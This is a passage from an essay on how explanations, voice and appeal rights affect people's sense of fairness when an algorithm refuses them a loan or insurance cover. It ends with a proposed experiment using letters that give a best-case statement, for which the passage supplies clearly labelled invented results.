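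Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested that explanation in 1990. An experimenter set a goal for students working on a scheduling task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter settled the goal, some could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and others had no chance to speak. Students who spoke afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did, and students who spoke beforehand thought it was fairer still. People evidently value being heard for its own sake, as well as for the influence it might give them.

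A lender could exploit this by inviting applicants to reply after its decision is final. It would gain some goodwill without any risk of having to reverse the decision. The letter should therefore tell the applicant whether her reply can still change the result.

A best-case statement isn't voice in this sense, because the lender writes it and the applicant may have said nothing about rent. Research on AI judges suggests it could have a similar effect in a different way. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people see AI judges as less fair than human ones, but that the gap narrows if the AI judge holds a hearing or gives decisions that are easier to interpret. People favoured human judges more because they believed them to be accurate and thorough than because they doubted that a party could speak to an AI judge or be understood by it.

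A paragraph that cites 72 payments of €900 looks thorough, whether or not the model gave the payments any weight.

### What people thought of Kim's refusal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of an appeal. They showed 267 people a story about Kim, whose bank had used an algorithm to refuse a loan for a house or a holiday. The story came in 24 versions, which differed in the purpose of the loan and in three features of the process:

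- The bank either gave no explanation or told Kim how much each factor had counted and what would have led to approval.
- The system either ran without human oversight or passed cases to an employee when its confidence was low.
- Kim either had no appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different human to decide afresh on the same information.

The explanation made people think that the bank had informed Kim more fairly. It had little effect on whether they thought the process was fair, apart from making it look more consistent. The right to appeal did make the process seem fairer, and the two kinds of appeal worked about equally well. Neither human oversight of the original decision nor the size of the stakes made a detectable difference.

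People's views of the process also predicted their overall judgement about three times as strongly as their views of the information did (coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27). A lender that wants applicants to see it as fair would therefore do better to offer an appeal than to improve its letters, though it can do both.

An appeal still left people doubtful that Kim had much of a say. These are average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3:

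| Appeal available | Kim could express her views | Kim could influence the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and send new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Fresh decision by a different human | −0.65 | −1.30 |

All six ratings are negative. The participants may have suspected that a bank would rarely reverse a decision, or thought that Kim should have had a hearing before the refusal. A best-case statement might improve the ratings in the first column, because it would give Kim a specific point to argue. It could do little for those in the second unless the bank also showed that such arguments sometimes succeed.

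The participants were judging somebody else's refusal and didn't have to decide whether to appeal. In an exploratory analysis, Yurrita and colleagues also found that participants who knew little about AI gained more from the explanation than those who knew a lot. People who know little about AI are presumably also less able to notice when an explanation is bad, so explanations may impress people more when they are less able to judge them.

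Other work suggests that it matters who hears the appeal. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found that people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers. They suggest this is because a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm. In a study of 223 people, Yurrita and Verma found that the human decision-maker's profile affected how fair the decision seemed by changing how able and honest that person appeared. A letter that tells the applicant who will read her appeal, and what that person can do, may therefore encourage her more than one that only promises "human review".

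### Which explanation people prefer

Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues showed 58 people five explanations of a refused home loan. The most popular, with 43% of the choices, combined a counterfactual with a list of how much each factor had counted. Participants also picked it most often when asked which explanations would most help someone contest the decision, with 29% of the choices, compared with 17% for a counterfactual alone. This is consistent with the view that a counterfactual is not much use in an appeal without other information.

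When asked what they would contest, 28 of the 58 picked the factors behind the decision or their weights, and 10 picked the use of AI itself. The applicant's argument about rent is of the first kind, since she objects to what the formula counts.

The style of explanation people prefer varies with the decision. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025), 698 Americans each read one of six scenarios and ranked six styles of explanation. The scenarios included a medical diagnosis, a film recommendation, a driving app's prediction of a late arrival, and a bank's refusal to lend to Jane, a 67-year-old retiree who wanted to renovate her home.

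Overall, people across the six scenarios preferred a complete explanation that listed every factor, but for Jane's loan they preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with a successful applicant. The researchers suggest that these suit decisions with a clear winning and losing side. Participants who liked them often said they were brief and showed what to improve. This is decent evidence that refused borrowers would want a counterfactual, although the study dates from 2022 and Jane was fictional.

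The reasons people gave for their rankings are less reassuring. In 135 of the responses, participants mentioned factors they thought did or didn't matter. One wrote that "income matters", and another thought unemployment was the only problem worth mentioning. If people prefer explanations that agree with what they already believe, a lender could please most applicants by blaming their income, whether or not income was the reason.

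### Whether the right people appeal

Appeals correct mistakes only if people who were wrongly refused appeal more often than people who were rightly refused. Feeling unfairly treated is a poor guide to whether a refusal was wrong, because almost any decision feels unfair to the person who loses. In an experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer varied how much an AI system revealed about its allocation of resources and whether the outcome was favourable. Whether the outcome was favourable was the strongest single predictor of whether people thought the system fair and trusted it.

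Esch, Fares and colleagues found something similar in *AI-Based Decision Making*, where they allocated university course topics to 329 people. They told some participants that a lecturer had made the allocation and others that an AI had, although the process was identical. Participants' reactions depended on whether they liked their topic, not on who had supposedly chosen it.

Explanations don't necessarily help people tell good decisions from bad ones either. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) studied people who made decisions with an AI's advice. Explanations that showed which features the AI had used changed how fair people thought the AI was, which affected how often they followed its advice. But the explanations didn't help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

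Unlike those participants, an affected person knows her own life. The applicant can recognise a wrong debt figure at once. But she probably doesn't know whether people with her rent record usually repay, so a letter arguing that they do might persuade her whether or not it is true. I therefore expect evidence about her own data to be more reliable than an argument in helping her judge whether to appeal.

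### How few people appeal

Far fewer people appeal in real life than the Dublin averages might suggest. Some of the best data comes from American health insurance. KFF found that people with HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1% of denials in 2023 and won about 44% of those appeals.

Appeals were more common that year in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare cover. These plans often require approval before treatment. According to KFF, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the plans' refusals, and the plans reversed about 82% of those.

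About 98 of every 1,000 refusals are reversed on appeal in Medicare Advantage, and fewer than 5 on HealthCare.gov. If only people with the best cases appealed, we might expect HealthCare.gov, which has fewer appeals, to have the higher success rate, but it had the lower one. This may mean that many people on HealthCare.gov give up on appeals they could win, but the two systems deal with different refusals. A doctor has a strong reason to challenge a refusal that is holding up treatment, while a patient may not bother to dispute a bill for treatment already received.

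A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence the insurer had. The doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal. This hardly matters to the patient, since she was entitled to the treatment and would not have got it without appealing.

These rates are a baseline for judging letters that include a best-case statement, but the success rate alone would mislead. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 refused people appeal and 4 win. After the insurer adds a best-case statement, 100 appeal and 30 win. Now 26 more people receive what they were entitled to, and 64 more lose an appeal. The success rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, which on its own looks like evidence of false hope.

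### An experiment on best-case statements

None of these experiments gave losing parties the best argument on their side, so their results can only suggest what it would do. Including that argument could make people more willing to accept a decision, as the Dublin result suggests a considerate letter does, but it could also give them a reason to fight it. Finding out which effect is stronger would take an experiment with real refusals, real appeals and a known right answer.

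An experiment could let people apply for a £10 bonus. Each participant submits a small file of work and supporting documents, and a language model decides whether the file meets published criteria. Two examiners who haven't seen the model's decision assess every refused file to establish whether the refusal was wrong. An appeal costs £1 and goes to another examiner, who can award the bonus.

The researchers would send each refused participant one of four letters at random:

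- the reasons alone
- the reasons and a counterfactual
- the reasons and a best-case statement
- the reasons and some polite general information, as long as the best-case statement but with no argument in it.

The last letter is there because of the Dublin finding about respect. If that letter changed people's behaviour as much as the best-case statement did, the argument in the statement would not be the cause of the change.

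The main measure is how many people appeal among those whom the model wrongly refused and among those whom it rightly refused. Here are some invented results for three of the letters:

| Letter | Appeals per 100 wrong refusals | Appeals per 100 right refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons alone | 30 | 20 |
| Reasons and counterfactual | 30 | 10 |
| Reasons and best case | 45 | 35 |

With these numbers, the counterfactual would improve on reasons alone, because it deters only people who would have lost. The best-case statement is harder to judge. It produces 15 more appeals per 100 in both groups, but most refusals by lenders are presumably right. If a lender refuses 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, the statement leads to 15 more sound appeals and 135 more hopeless ones. At €50 for each review, the lender spends an extra €7,500 to correct 15 refusals, or €500 each. That would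 be worthwhile for mortgages but not for €10 phone contracts. If the statement encouraged only people with sound appeals, each correction would cost €50.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the best-case statement raises appeals from 30% to 40% among wrongly refused people and leaves them at 20% among the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the statement affects the two groups differently, the researchers would need about 600 people for each combination of letter and type of refusal. With four letters and two types of refusal, that is 4,800 people, half of them wrongly refused. A good model might not make enough mistakes, so the researchers could use a weaker one and pay the bonus at the end to everyone it had wrongly refused.

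The researchers should also separate two kinds of wrong refusal. In the first kind, the model overlooks a document in the file, much as the loan formula leaves out rent. In the second, the file contains an error that only the participant could recognise, like the repaid loan on the applicant's credit record. A best-case statement should probably help with the first kind. For the second, the researchers can read the appeals to see whether people copied the model's argument and didn't mention the error.

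Finally, researchers should ask people twice how fairly they were treated, once after the letter and again after the appeal. Someone who felt respected when she read the case in her favour may feel differently after paying £1 to make that case and losing.
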